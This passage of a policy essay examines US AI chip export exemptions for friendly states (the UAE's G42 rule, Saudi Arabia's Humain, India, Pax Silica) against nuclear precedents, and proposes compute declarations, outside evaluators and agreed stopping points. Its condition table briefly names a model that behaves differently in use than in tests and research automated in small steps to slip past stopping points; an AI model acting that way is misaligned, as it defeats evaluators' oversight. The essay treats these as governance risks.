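The approval for G42 and Core42 has an expiry date, which improves on the Indian deal. It lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the two become American companies or the department approves them again. Washington can therefore end the approval by doing nothing, whereas it has to act to end its agreement with India. If the two did become American companies, Washington could also give them orders directly.

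The other restrictions concern China. Approved buyers still need a license if the chips are for a company based in China, or for training a model for such a company when the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The rule sets no limit on the size of a training run and requires no testing of models.

It also removes a regular opportunity to ask questions. Government officials had disagreed over the earlier licenses for G42, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told Reuters that the new arrangement leaves no room for that debate. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that reports had raised concerns about technology reaching China, and that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 percent of a Trump family crypto company. Her second objection points to a problem that did not arise in the nuclear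 cases, because other governments may suspect that a friendly state can buy an exemption.

### Conditions, and how a breach would show

Four conditions would address the dangers that friendliness does not. None of them would work alone.

| Condition | How a breach would show | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Declared computing capacity | Power use or chip locations that do not match the declaration | Computing power rented abroad |
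| Protected model weights | Large data transfers, or copies appearing elsewhere | Theft by an insider |
| Outside evaluators | Refused access, or a model that behaves differently in use than in tests | A model that only the company's own staff use |
| Agreed stopping points | Work that continues after evaluators call for a halt | Research that the company automates in small steps |

To avoid the weaknesses of the Dimona visits, the entrant's evaluators should work at the site throughout the run. They should also answer to neither government, since Washington would again be reluctant to learn that a friend had cheated.

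Stopping points need the most precise wording, because a clause such as "stop if the model becomes dangerous" would lead to an argument just when the entrant might need to stop. A better clause would name an event, such as the first time AI systems propose, run and judge experiments for a week without a researcher's approval. The entrant would then pause until the evaluators had finished a fixed set of tests. Because companies automate gradually, the evaluators would also need records of how much of the research people still do.

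Penalties should start small, because a drastic one invites a waiver, as the Solarz amendment did. Washington could hold back the next batch of chips if a declaration was late, suspend software support if evaluators lost access, and end the exemption only if the entrant ignored an agreed stop. But the first penalty works only while some chips are still undelivered, which is another reason to spread deliveries out.

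### Washington's other arrangements

No existing arrangement has all four conditions.

| Arrangement | What it provides | Limits on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| UAE rule | License-free chips for approved buyers | Restrictions on Chinese use |
| Saudi Arabia | Licensed chips for Humain | Security and reporting conditions |
| India | Pax Silica membership and AI cooperation | None known |
| Pax Silica | Shared principles on supply chains | None |
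| White House accord | Safety teams and outside auditors at six companies | Voluntary, with no agreed cap |
| US–China dialogue | Talks and a channel for AI incidents | None published |

Saudi Arabia is not in the favored group that includes the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let Humain, owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. This gives Washington more control than the UAE rule, because any further purchase requires a new decision.

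India's AI cooperation with Washington has grown alongside its nuclear cooperation. In July 2026 S. Paul Kapur, the State Department's senior official for South Asia, discussed both at a meeting attended by Condoleezza Rice, who had helped get the 2008 exemption through Congress (Pandey, 2026, *US, India Expand Defence, Civil Nuclear Cooperation, Says Senior US Official*). India had already joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, sooner than Bhandari had expected (Bhandari, 2026, *India Signs the Pax Silica*).

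Pax Silica dates from December 2025. On 15 November 2026, ten governments, including Israel, India and the UAE, signed its San Francisco Declaration. They promised to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure such as ports and energy networks, and proposed five working groups, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The declaration addresses theft and hostile control of technology, which would help with the security of model weights. But Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that it does not specify how members will carry out their promises or who will pay. The most practical project is a cargo verification system, beginning in Panama, for which Washington has proposed up to $50 million. If it worked, it could help catch smuggled chips.

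Pax Silica's leaders do not see the group as a means of restraint. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said in June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction," according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). A friendly entrant could join and keep every promise in the declaration while training a model of any size.

The White House accord of September 2026 comes closer to setting safety conditions, but it applies to companies. Reuters reported in December that six American firms, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments are voluntary, so if Washington asked the entrant for binding ones, the entrant could reasonably ask why American laboratories had not accepted the same.

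The dialogue with China also dates from September 2026, when Washington announced it and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit. Trump said in November that he and Xi agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In the invented case, Washington could still use the channel to tell Beijing about the entrant's program before Chinese intelligence drew its own conclusions.

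### How Beijing might reply

China could answer an American exemption by sponsoring a client of its own. It might lend engineers to the client, rent it computing power in Chinese data centers and give it an openly published model to build on. As at Chashma, it could justify this help by citing an older agreement, such as a technology partnership, instead of the American exemption.

China's main constraint is its shortage of advanced chips, which the United States may be easing. It has approved some chip sales to Chinese companies, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). Buying American chips could let China supply more of its own to a client state, much as importing uranium could let India use more of its own for weapons.

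The two powers are also competing for partners. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft American letter warning 35 governments that they cannot also join China's rival AI framework. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily responded to the San Francisco Declaration by calling the group behind it an exclusive "small circle" and saying that a few countries cannot define AI governance for everyone (*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, 2026). If most countries have to choose a side, each power will judge its own friends, and neither will accept the other's judgment.

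Washington could reduce this risk by raising the subject first, which it failed to do before the Indian waiver. It could give Beijing the site's location, capacity and stopping points, and propose that any Chinese client declare the same. Beijing might refuse or name a client that Washington dislikes. Either answer would be more useful before the first chips left the United States than afterward.

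### Deterrence among more than two states

MAIM was designed mainly with the United States and China in mind. More states would make mistakes more likely. Two states watching each other create two chances for one to misread another, and five create 20. Suppose each chance carries an independent 2 percent risk per year of an unjustified attack. The risk of at least one attack in a year then rises from about 4 percent with two states to 33 percent with five. The percentages are invented, and small states could not sabotage everyone, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of states.

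The threat would also be greater for the entrant than for the United States or China. Mazarr argues that neither of those countries could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Because the entrant has only one site, its program would be the easiest to attack, even though it would at first be one of the least dangerous.

Mazarr wants Washington and Beijing to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects, and would rely on hardened and dispersed infrastructure for further protection. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would make a latecomer less alarming. But this promise would not protect the entrant unless the two powers extended it to third countries. They would then need a way to decide which countries qualified, and the conditions above would be a reasonable start.

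Other proposals would replace mutual threats with shared control. The researcher Haydn Belfield has suggested that countries get access to the best chips only if they accept oversight of large training runs, and that an international agency evaluate models. A more ambitious design would put most frontier computing power in a few secure sites under an international body and give member states their own means of halting a dangerous run. This would solve the entrant's problem by making a separate national program unnecessary. It would also require the United States and China to give up control of their most valuable machines, which neither has shown any interest in doing.

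### A partner or a precedent

The argument for accepting the entrant is that it would help enforce the rules. It could report attempted thefts, track chips on its territory and refuse to rent computing power to a suspicious project. Its evaluators would learn how a frontier model behaves outside an American company. Refusing it might only send it to China, where Washington would see much less. India's record suggests that the help may be modest, since its exemption did little to change how it handled nuclear exports.

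The argument against accommodating a friendly entrant is that it would show every other government that friendly states can get special terms. A second friend would ask for the same terms, and China could cite the precedent whenever Washington complained about a Chinese client. The entrant might also be a poor enforcer, since it would depend on customers and investors in the countries it was supposed to watch.

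An ordinary data center does not violate MAIM, so Washington could accept the entrant's program and supply the chips while still insisting that the entrant stop at the same point as everyone else. China could then demand equal treatment for a client only by accepting the same inspections and stopping points. If Washington instead promised to protect the entrant whatever the entrant did with its models, it would be granting a real exemption, and a rival could make the same promise to a client without requiring inspections or stopping points.
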